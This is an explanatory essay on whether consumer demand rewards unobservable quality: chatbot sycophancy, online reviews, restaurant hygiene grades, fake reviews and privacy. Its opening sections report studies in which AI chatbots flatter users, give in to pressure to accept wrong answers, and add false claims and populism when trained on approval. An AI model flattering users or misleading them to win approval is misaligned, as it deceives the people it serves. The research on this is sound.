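In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In a sample of conversations after the release, OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 per cent of users, which would be about 1.2 million out of 800 million.

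By mid-October Altman said that the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems, and that users could soon choose among personalities that included "candid" and "friendly". The same month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". In a message that four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an attached memo was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In early December, according to press reports, Altman declared a "code red" and put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, as Google's Gemini gained ground.

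A chatbot can become friendlier without returning to false agreement, but the two are hard to separate in training. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares models before and after training for warmth, using the same questions with and without a user's mistaken guess. This isolates the errors that come from going along with the user. The paper doesn't show that OpenAI's new personalities increased false agreement, since a company can also change a chatbot's tone through instructions, without retraining.

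### Do people prefer flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

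The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right than those who got a critical one, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. People still liked the sycophantic chatbot better. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

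The comparison was hardly neutral, though, because the researchers had told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone might prefer a flattering chatbot to a harshly critical one and still prefer an honest, friendly one to both. The experiment also recorded only whether people said they would use the chatbot again, not whether they did.

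In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots and then choose one to continue with. One was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, offering several perspectives without taking sides. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected from random choice. People who picked it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

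In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned a sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than those assigned a neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70). OpenAI has promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but that may not reduce sycophancy, since three weeks of flattery did not put people off. On social platforms, longer testing did expose the problem with some low-quality content, because it drove users away within months.

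However, flattery makes a chatbot more appealing only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth version without special instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. In another, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one version and rated it on a five-point scale.

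| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction relative to the objective version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were clearly less satisfied with the objective version, but the differences among the other three were too small to distinguish from chance. Even the version without special instructions sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time on three sets of questions with two possible answers, where 50 per cent would be neutral. OpenAI's later models apparently still tend to agree with users, although a model may behave differently in ChatGPT than when tested outside it.

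Participants may have rated the objective version lower because of its manner rather than its disagreement, since Naveed and Fain did not vary the two separately. They found no difference in how many messages people exchanged with each version, but this is weak evidence about engagement because participants were paid and were limited to seven exchanges per topic.

Open flattery can even put people off. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), warmth ratings mostly fell once replies became openly sycophantic. The exception was advice about conflicts in personal relationships, where ratings rose again for the most extreme flattery. The general pattern fits the reaction to HH, which told one user who was mocking it that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. It also suggests that users will dislike flattery they notice but still favor milder flattery that they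 mistake for understanding.

### Training on simulated buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, recreated training on approval on a small scale. Two small AI models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. They wrote two versions of each message, and a third model, playing 20 different characters, chose the version each character preferred and gave reasons. El and Zou trained the first two models on the winning messages and, in one method, on the characters' reasons as well. Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new items, and another AI model checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms.

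The table gives results for the method that used reasons. A model that had gained nothing would win 50 per cent of its contests. Each row describes a single trained model, whereas the paper's abstract pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
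| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in every row except the last, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Populist rhetoric also increased, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent of Llama's.

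But the falsehoods can explain only a small part of the gain in sales. Llama's pitches won 5.9 points more than an even split. Even if the 2.6 per cent of pitches with false claims had won every vote, they would have contributed only about 1.3 of those points. A seller in this experiment who deleted every false pitch would therefore keep most of the advantage. The checker may have missed vaguer exaggeration, such as praise for "high-quality materials". Populism, by contrast, was common enough to account for the whole gain in votes.

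Simulated audiences can show which message appeals on a first reading. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the simulated result. El and Zou made this check only for sales. Simulated shoppers never receive the product, ask for a refund or warn a friend, so the experiment leaves out reputation and repeat custom, the most likely punishments for a lie. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. They also didn't vary the number of rivals, so the results are better evidence about training on approval than about competition.

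The harms depended partly on who was judging. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by facts such as age and income instead of life stories, the trained models again became more popular. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by about 6 per cent.

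A supplier can also refuse a training job. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### What would restraint cost?

The April rollback is evidence against the idea that competition traps companies into flattering users. OpenAI withdrew a model that test users had reportedly returned to more often, and it did so within days, without waiting for its rivals. But by then the flattery was a public embarrassment, so keeping the model might have harmed OpenAI more than withdrawing it. Users could easily recognise the fault, which made reputational pressure unusually effective.

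GPT-5 is a harder test, because OpenAI made the default model less validating even though many users had liked the old one. About two months later, the head of ChatGPT was treating users' lack of enthusiasm for it as a competitive problem. That shows OpenAI was under pressure, but not that it had to give in. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500 million in April to 800 million by the autumn, but that period covers both the flattering models and the less validating one, so nobody outside the company can tell from the totals how many people GPT-5 drove away. A goal of 5 per cent more daily users also looks more like an attempt to grow faster than an attempt to survive, although OpenAI did need investors to believe in its growth.

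Lawsuits may change companies' incentives. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death claims. A large award would attach a financial cost to harm that looks like success when companies measure how often users return.

OpenAI's other answer is to let users choose the chatbot's personality. Some users do seem to want candour, since 45 per cent of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the neutral or the challenging chatbot after trying all three. However, few people change a default setting, as Meta found when it let users hide like counts. Users also need to realise that they are being flattered if they are to choose a more candid personality. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

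## Online ratings and reviews as a check on quality

A diner usually recognizes a bad meal, unlike a chatbot user who mistakes flattery for good advice, but only after paying for it. Online reviews let diners share what they learned with later customers, which gives restaurants a reason to care about quality that nobody could inspect beforehand. But star ratings are also a metric that sellers compete on.

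### When does a bad review cost enough?

Repeat business can keep a seller honest, as in Klein and Leffler's model, but a restaurant beside a motorway may serve each diner only once. Reviews can take the place of repeat business because strangers can read one diner's complaint.

Suppose a seller saves £5 each time it sends a buyer shoddy goods, and normally makes £1 of profit per sale. If the cheated buyer posts a complaint that drives away 20 later customers, the seller loses £20. But if only half of cheated buyers notice the fault, and one in five of those writes a review, only one in ten complains. The average cost of cheating a buyer is then £2, less than the £5 saved, so cheating is still profitable. A larger audience for reviews could make it unprofitable, provided readers believe them.

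Even widely read reviews can't reveal faults that buyers never notice. Economists call something an experience good if buyers can judge it after using it, and a credence good if they can't judge it even then. A car repair is often a credence good. A mechanic who replaces a whole gearbox when a cheap seal would have fixed the problem returns a car that runs well, and may get five stars. Many purchases are a mixture. A meal is mostly an experience good, but diners can't judge the cleanliness of the kitchen, and someone who falls ill two days later may blame the wrong meal.

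### What a star is worth

Restaurants with more stars could earn more simply because they are better. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Michael Luca of Harvard Business School separated the effect of the stars from the effect of quality. He used the fact that the review site Yelp rounded average ratings to the nearest half star, so that it displayed an average of 3.24 as three stars and 3.25 as three and a half (The Harvard Crimson, 2011). Restaurants just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally good, so a sudden difference in their revenue must come from the stars displayed.

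Luca matched the ratings with tax records from Washington State and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. A restaurant with annual sales of $500,000 would therefore gain roughly $12,500 to $22,500 a year from an extra half star. Ratings affected the revenue of independent restaurants but not of chains, which lost market share as more people used Yelp. Travellers who once chose a familiar hamburger chain, as in Akerlof's example, could now find out which local cafés were good.

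On eBay, where buyers and sellers are usually strangers, buyers also pay more to sellers with a good reputation. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names with no history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more under the established name.

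Both results support the selection claim, since buyers reward a good rating, but neither shows that sellers improved anything to get one. Luca's design also reveals a weakness in the ratings. One extra review might raise a restaurant's average by 0.01, and that difference can bring in a half star's worth of revenue.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years without requiring restaurants to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within two months the county had introduced grade cards for restaurant windows. Inspectors started from 100 points and deducted points for violations, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for evidence of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card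 showed the number instead of a letter.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores and tax records from before and after restaurants had to post hygiene grade cards. Before the requirement, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant in the sample. It rose by 0.7 per cent at those with a B and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C.

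So before 1998, a restaurant that cleaned its kitchen paid for the work and got no detectable extra revenue, much as the theory of the trap would predict. The cards made it profitable for a restaurant to clean up even if its competitors did not. Some cities in the county at first let restaurants choose whether to display their cards. Hygiene scores there still rose by 3.9 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent where display was compulsory. A believable, standard card may have been most of what clean restaurants needed, although owners in those cities may also have been preparing for display to become compulsory.

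Higher restaurant inspection scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie's main evidence for cleaner kitchens was that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20 per cent in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. The finding became famous, and nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after it was published.

The finding that restaurant grade cards reduced illness has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They found that a major salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced, and that illness was already falling from its 1994 peak. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties that had not changed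 their grading, they found nearly the same "effect".

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the figures would look the same if the cards had done nothing for health and the outbreak had ended.

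Some later evidence comes from New York City, which introduced letter grades in 2010. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections then fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state. This again compares one place with its surroundings, so an outbreak or another local change could mislead researchers in the same way.

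Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the evidence that customers rewarded an A still stands. But doubt about the illness figures again raises the question of whether inspectors were lenient. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment*, describes a suspicious cluster of Los Angeles scores at exactly 90, the lowest A. In 2017 the county began deducting 3 extra points when an inspection found more than one 4-point violation. A restaurant with only two such violations had previously scored 92, an A, but now scored 89, a B. The change made the grading rules stricter, but it also gave sympathetic inspectors a stronger reason not to record the second violation.

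### Brands before the cards

Reputation already helped keep restaurants clean before 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain or having more repeat customers in the area gave a restaurant a reason to stay clean, but that franchised restaurants tended to free-ride on the chain's name. This complicates Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, in which a franchisee can safely have strong incentives because neglect would reduce the restaurant's value. A dirty kitchen also harms the chain's other restaurants, which the franchisee doesn't own.

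Brands and ordinary inspections had not done much to keep restaurants clean. Only a quarter of Los Angeles restaurants had A-grade hygiene before hygiene grade cards were introduced, according to an article on the research in Choices, a magazine about food and farming. Customers could not see most of what went on in the kitchen, and inspectors could not punish violations at a restaurant that scored above 60.

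Review sites can carry official findings as well as diners' opinions. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with Yelp and San Francisco to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers responded to the scores, and more so when Yelp added a prominent alert.

### Why almost everyone gets five stars

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers had become much more positive over time in five online marketplaces. Ratings could have risen because sellers improved or bad ones left, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), estimated that at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise in one marketplace came from raters applying lower standards.

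They attribute this to raters not wanting to hurt the person they are rating. If most sellers have an average of 4.5, four stars looks like a complaint, so a fairly satisfied customer gives five. That raises the average, and soon even 4.5 looks poor. The scale stops at five, so good and very good sellers end up with similar ratings.

The researchers were able to test this when the marketplace suddenly began to publish feedback that had been private. Raters had been candid in private, but scores started to inflate once the feedback was public. This is an unusual case of Goodhart's law because the customers, rather than the sellers, distorted the measure once they knew that someone's living depended on it.

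Some raters also have reason to fear retaliation from sellers, which buyers on eBay used to face when they left negative feedback. After eBay changed its rules to prevent this, Saeedi observed that the marketplace's overall quality improved. The change made honest complaints safer and cost eBay far less than inspecting the goods would have.

### The customers who say nothing

Many disappointed buyers leave no feedback. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, by Nosko and Tadelis, uses this missing feedback as information by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all the seller's transactions rather than by all the ratings received.

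| Seller | Sales | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Positive share of ratings | Positive share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 1 | 98% | 60% |
| B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30% |

In this invented example, B has the better record by the usual measure, but twice as many of A's customers were pleased enough to leave positive feedback. Some buyers who leave no feedback are just busy, but there is no obvious reason why B should have so many more of them than A.

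Nosko and Tadelis then changed eBay's search results for a random group of buyers, so that sellers with positive feedback on a high share of their sales appeared more often. These buyers were significantly more likely than the others to buy on eBay again, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), an economist's post on the site Digitopoly, explains that a seller's own incentive to treat buyers well is too weak, because a buyer who has a bad experience may give up on eBay altogether, which loses other sellers a customer too.

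Akerlof's sellers had the same problem, because the benefit of one seller's good quality went mostly to the group. The difference is that eBay owns the marketplace and loses money when buyers leave. It therefore has a commercial reason to correct the ranking, and it can do so for all sellers at once, much as the European Union could change the emissions test for all car makers.

Biased ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and a survey, and found that after 25 transactions buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. Buyers can learn to treat 98 per cent as a poor score if they know that good sellers get 99.5 per cent. These results are encouraging for people buying from established sellers, but less so for those buying from a firm that opened last week, or one that closes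 and reopens under another name whenever its record gets bad.

### Star ratings and laboratory tests

It is harder to check whether products with better ratings are actually better. *Navigating by the stars* (2016), by Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein, compares average ratings on Amazon with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. It covers 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms.

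CU Boulder (2016) reports that when two products in the same category were compared, the one with the higher rating also did better in tests only 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Many average ratings were based on too few reviews to mean much. Ratings also failed to predict second-hand prices, and they were higher for more expensive products. In *Should We Reach for the Stars*, Köcher and Köcher later confirmed the weak link between ratings and test scores.

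Consumer Reports doesn't measure everything that buyers want, so some of the disagreement may be reasonable. An owner who gives a bike helmet five stars because it is comfortable is right about the comfort. But few owners ever crash in their helmets, and parents can't learn from ordinary use how a car seat performs in a collision. Crash protection is the most important quality of these products, but most reviewers never experience it, and a high rating may even distract buyers from it.

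### Buying the rating

A seller can also raise its rating by faking reviews instead of pleasing customers. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Luca and Georgios Zervas studied the restaurant reviews that Yelp's software filters out as suspicious, about 16 per cent of the total. They used these as a proxy for fake reviews, though the software must sometimes flag honest reviews and miss well-disguised fakes.

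Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported, when the research was under review, that restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to receive suspicious praise. Restaurants with more competitors nearby were more likely to praise themselves and to attack their rivals. Chains, which gain little from Yelp, were less likely to cheat. Competition thus seems to encourage cheating, and the restaurants that cheat are the ones with the most to gain from a better rating.

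There is an organised market for fake Amazon reviews, in which sellers recruit shoppers through private Facebook groups and pay them to buy a product and praise it. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected these offers by hand and tracked the products' ratings and sales. They found offers for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high average ratings.

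Ratings rose for a short time after sellers bought fake reviews. He and colleagues used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to test whether the fake reviews caused extra sales, and concluded that they had a large effect. When sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that sellers mostly used fake reviews to sell poor products rather than to introduce good but unknown ones.

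Purchased reviews also raise the ratings of new products more, because new products usually have fewer honest reviews. Ten purchased five-star reviews raise the average rating of a product with 20 honest reviews from 3.5 to 4.0, but they would raise the same average only to 3.53 for a product with 500 honest reviews.

An honest seller in this market loses sales to rivals who cheat, but He and colleagues' results don't show how many honest sellers leave the market or start cheating as a result. When two equally good sellers both buy reviews, neither gains an advantage, so both would save money by agreeing to stop. A seller of bad goods, however, would be worse off under that agreement, so sellers are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves.

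### American and British rules

American law already treated paid or self-written reviews as deceptive advertising. In October 2024 a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, made it easier to punish businesses for such reviews. It bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including reviews by AI, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Businesses that knowingly break the rule can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies that it suspected of breaking the rule.

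Britain put more of the burden on the sites. Since April 2025 a business that publishes reviews has had to take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide for itself that a firm has broken the law, and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The CMA had already investigated Google and Amazon under older law. In January 2025 Google promised the CMA to put warnings on the pages of British businesses that used fake reviews, and in June Amazon promised to ban sellers and reviewers who broke its rules.

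The British approach has an advantage because a review site can see patterns across thousands of accounts that customers and rivals can't. A marketplace has a reason to stop fake reviews, since eBay's experience suggests that it loses buyers when they get bad goods, but it also earns a fee on each sale that a fake review brings in. Outsiders can't easily tell whether enforcement is working, since a successful fake looks like an honest review.

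AI makes false reviews cheaper to write, but the main expense for sellers who buy them on Amazon has been paying real shoppers to make real purchases, which AI can't do as easily. The danger is greater on sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase, where a restaurant could use AI to produce a hundred reviews in an afternoon that seem to come from different diners. Those sites may have to rely less on the text of a review and more on evidence that the reviewer was there.

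### Faults that customers never discover

Reviews give sellers a reason to avoid faults that customers notice quickly, can trace to the seller, and mind enough to report, such as cold food or a parcel that never arrives. They work less well where complaining feels unkind or where a seller can start again under a new name. Checking kitchen hygiene took inspections as well as reviews, because inspectors could look in places that diners couldn't see.

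Medical advice is harder to review, because a patient can report that a doctor was late or rude but seldom whether the diagnosis was right. If one doctor prescribes antibiotics for colds, which they do nothing to treat, and another explains why they won't help, the first may well get better reviews, for much the same reason that people liked the flattering chatbots. An official grade could include things that patients can't judge, but Leslie doubted that the success of the restaurant cards would carry over to American health insurers, and the report cards for surgeons suggest that he had reason to. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that insurers' customers want different things, and that insurers might work towards the grade even if it used the wrong criteria.

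Reviews also leave out people who didn't buy the product, such as those who breathed the exhaust from a Volkswagen diesel. The car's owner could honestly praise its power and low fuel bills. Even if every customer had left an honest rating, making the exhaust cleaner would not have raised the car's ratings.

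## Privacy and whether consumers pay for what they cannot observe

A shopper knows when a parcel hasn't arrived, but not when the shop has sold her address. If junk mail starts coming a month later, she can't tell which of a dozen companies to blame, so she can't warn other buyers in a review. Yet people regularly tell pollsters that they care a great deal about privacy. If consumer demand can protect a good that buyers want but cannot observe, it should protect privacy.

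The privacy paradox is the apparent mismatch between what people say about privacy and how readily they give up personal data. Researchers have tested it by giving people real choices with small sums of money at stake.

### Pizza, gift cards and DVDs

Athey, Catalini, Moehring and Tucker built an experiment into the launch of digital wallets for thousands of MIT students. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026) reports that the random order in which students saw the wallets affected which one they adopted, often against their stated views on privacy. Telling students more about the trade-offs didn't change this.

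The researchers also offered one group a free pizza in return for three friends' email addresses. The World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017) reports that an overwhelming majority took the pizza. Some students would have given the addresses for nothing, so that figure alone doesn't show the pizza's effect. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy, which is better evidence. But the result is a poor guide to the price students would put on their own privacy.

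For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh a gift card for filling in a survey. One card was worth $10 and anonymous, while the other was worth $12 but let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, and the rest chose between the two.

| How the shopper met the choice | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
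|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap it | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described second | 26.7% |
| Received the $12 card, could swap it | 9.7% |

All the women in the table had the same two options and could swap in seconds. Half of those who already had privacy refused to give it up for $2, but nine in ten of those who didn't have it wouldn't pay $2 to get it. Acquisti and colleagues say this gap between selling and buying is larger for privacy than for ordinary goods in similar studies. A company that collects data by default and sells privacy as an extra will therefore find few buyers, and may conclude that its customers don't care about privacy. If it had offered privacy by default, it might have concluded that half of them cared quite a lot. However, the women were disclosing their purchases to researchers,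 and might have been warier of an advertiser.

Neither of those experiments had competing sellers. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, let 225 students in Berlin buy a DVD from one of two online shops. Both shops asked for the buyer's name, postal address and email address. One also required date of birth and monthly income, while the other also asked for just year of birth and favourite colour. For some students the prices were equal, and for others the more intrusive shop was €1 cheaper.

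| Prices | Bought from the intrusive shop | Bought from the other shop |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive shop €1 cheaper | 39 | 3 |
| Equal | 15 | 17 |

This experiment is close to a direct test of unilateral correction, and the result is discouraging. A shop that asked for less data attracted hardly any extra customers at the same price, and lost nearly all its customers when it charged €1 more. *Price versus privacy* (Preibusch, Kübler and Beresford, 2013), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the cheaper, more intrusive shop also took more revenue.

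Yet when prices were equal, 13 of the intrusive shop's 15 customers gave a clear opinion of its privacy practices, and all 13 were dissatisfied. They may have bought there anyway because they thought the choice made little difference, since the two shops were supposedly branches of the same retailer and both passed the data to Amazon. The sample was also small, as only 74 students bought anything. But in a later experiment with cinema tickets, the seller that asked for less data won a larger share of the market at equal prices when people were shopping in their normal surroundings, according to a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers. That trial produced only 139 transactions and observations.

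### A privacy rating beside the price

The DVD buyers could see what information each shop asked for, but not how the shop would use it. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007) tried to show shoppers this. They used a search engine that rated each shop's privacy policy and displayed the rating as up to four green boxes next to the price.

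Participants used their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and, as a more sensitive purchase, a vibrator, each for about $15. The researchers gave them a fixed sum and let them keep the change, so buying from a more private shop left them with less money. One group saw the privacy ratings, another saw no ratings, and a third saw the same green boxes but believed they showed how accessible a site was to people with poor sight.

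People who saw the privacy ratings paid an average of 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the vibrator, about 4 per cent more than those who saw no ratings. People who saw accessibility ratings shopped much like those who saw none, so the mere presence of ratings did not explain the difference. In the published version, 47.4 per cent of those who saw privacy ratings bought their batteries from a site rated "high privacy", compared with 5.6 per cent of those who saw none, according to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011).

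Clean restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles likewise earned nothing extra until customers could see a hygiene grade. But Tsai and colleagues had screened out the 12.5 per cent of applicants who were least worried about privacy, and they aimed for only 16 people in each group. People may also notice an unusual rating more in a laboratory than they would at home. The rating was based on each shop's own policy, so it measured what the shop promised. A dishonest shop could have received four boxes by writing a better policy, whereas inspectors checked the restaurants' kitchens.

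### What do these choices reveal?

The DVD purchases fit the simplest explanation, that people don't value privacy much and tell surveys what they think they ought to say. That explanation doesn't easily account for the gift card results, where shoppers' willingness to trade privacy for the same $2 depended on which card they already held.

A second interpretation is that people lack information or have given up. Someone who assumes that companies will get her data anyway has no reason to turn down a €1 discount, even if she resents being asked for it. This would explain the dissatisfied DVD buyers. But resigned and indifferent customers behave the same way, so a shop can't use its sales figures to tell them apart.

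People also sometimes prefer not to know how a choice affects their privacy. *Privacy and Information Avoidance* describes an experiment in which people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy still gave their data away for a small bonus if they could avoid seeing the consequences. They didn't avoid information when choosing between two sums of money. If people avoid looking, publishing more information will help less than Tsai's result suggests.

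*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) uses an online field experiment to argue that uncertainty about risk drives consumers' privacy choices. A buyer can't work out how likely a shop is to leak her income or how much a leak would harm her, so her decision is weak evidence of how much she cares about privacy.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects the comparison itself in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). Someone who gives a shop her date of birth for €1 has judged the risk of one disclosure to one shop. It doesn't follow that she places little value on privacy in general or wants other people to have less of it. Solove also thinks that nobody can manage their privacy one decision at a time, because there are far too many decisions, and that the law should regulate what companies do with data instead of relying on consent.

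Solove seems right that the experiments don't measure what privacy is worth. But companies earn money from people's choices, not from their general values. If customers choose a cheaper, more intrusive shop, it gets their business even if they would all vote for a privacy law. His argument therefore supports regulation but gives little hope that consumer demand will protect privacy.

The price of privacy might also be low among people who value it highly and understand the risks, because one person's data often reveal something about others, as the MIT students' address books did. Suppose it is worth £10 to Anna to keep her political views private. If her friends' posts already let a platform guess most of what it wants to know, keeping her own data back might protect only £2 of that value, so she would sell her data for anything above £2. Her friends are in the same position because of her.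 They could all end up selling their data for little more than £2, even though each values privacy at £10, and an economist who looked only at the sales would conclude that they cared little about it. Platforms can exploit this. The Living Library's *How good are privacy guarantees* summarises a model in which platforms prefer arrangements that tie each user's privacy to the choices of others, which leaves users significantly worse off.

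### Apple changes the default

In April 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could track people who didn't find the setting to stop it. Estimates of the share who agreed range from about a quarter to nearly half, depending on which apps and users an analytics firm counted. Most people refused tracking when asked, though they gave up nothing they could see by refusing.

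The change was expensive for companies that sold targeted advertising. Meta told investors in February 2022 that it would lose about $10 billion in revenue that year, against total revenue of about $118 billion in 2021. Apple could afford to be strict because it makes most of its money from devices and services. It also applied the change to every iPhone app at once, much as a regulator would, so no app maker had to give up tracking while its rivals continued. An app maker that had asked its users the same question in 2020 would have borne the loss alone.

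But Apple also sells advertising, and competition authorities suspected that it was stricter with its rivals than with itself. Germany's authority reached a preliminary view against Apple in February 2025. France's fined it €150 million that March, accepting the aim of protecting privacy but finding Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate, partly because other publishers often had to ask users for consent twice. Italy's fined it more than €98 million in December. Apple maintained that the prompt gave users a clear choice and that it held itself to a higher standard than other developers. A powerful seller can evidently fix a problem that its suppliers can't fix alone, but it will also decide which firms bear the burden of the fix.

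The wording and layout of such prompts matter too. *Designing Consent* reports a field experiment with cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. When the design was not manipulated, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Putting an option behind an extra click led many of them to choose one that was easier to reach, and many closed the banner without choosing, so the default applied.

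### Would people pay for a safer or more private chatbot?

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, but can't see who reads the conversations or whether the company trains its next model on them. Anyone who pastes in a friend's message also discloses the friend's data. If the gift-card result carries over to chatbots, private default settings will protect far more conversations than a paid privacy option would.

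There is little direct evidence of what people would pay for a more private or safer AI product. In experiments on other industries, *The market for privacy* (Eggers et al.) found that consumers cared about how companies collect, store and use data even when they had to trade it off against price. But participants in such experiments are given a description of each company's practices, and real companies seldom describe theirs as clearly. Safety may be harder to sell than privacy, since people who like flattering answers may not recognise a safer chatbot as the better one.

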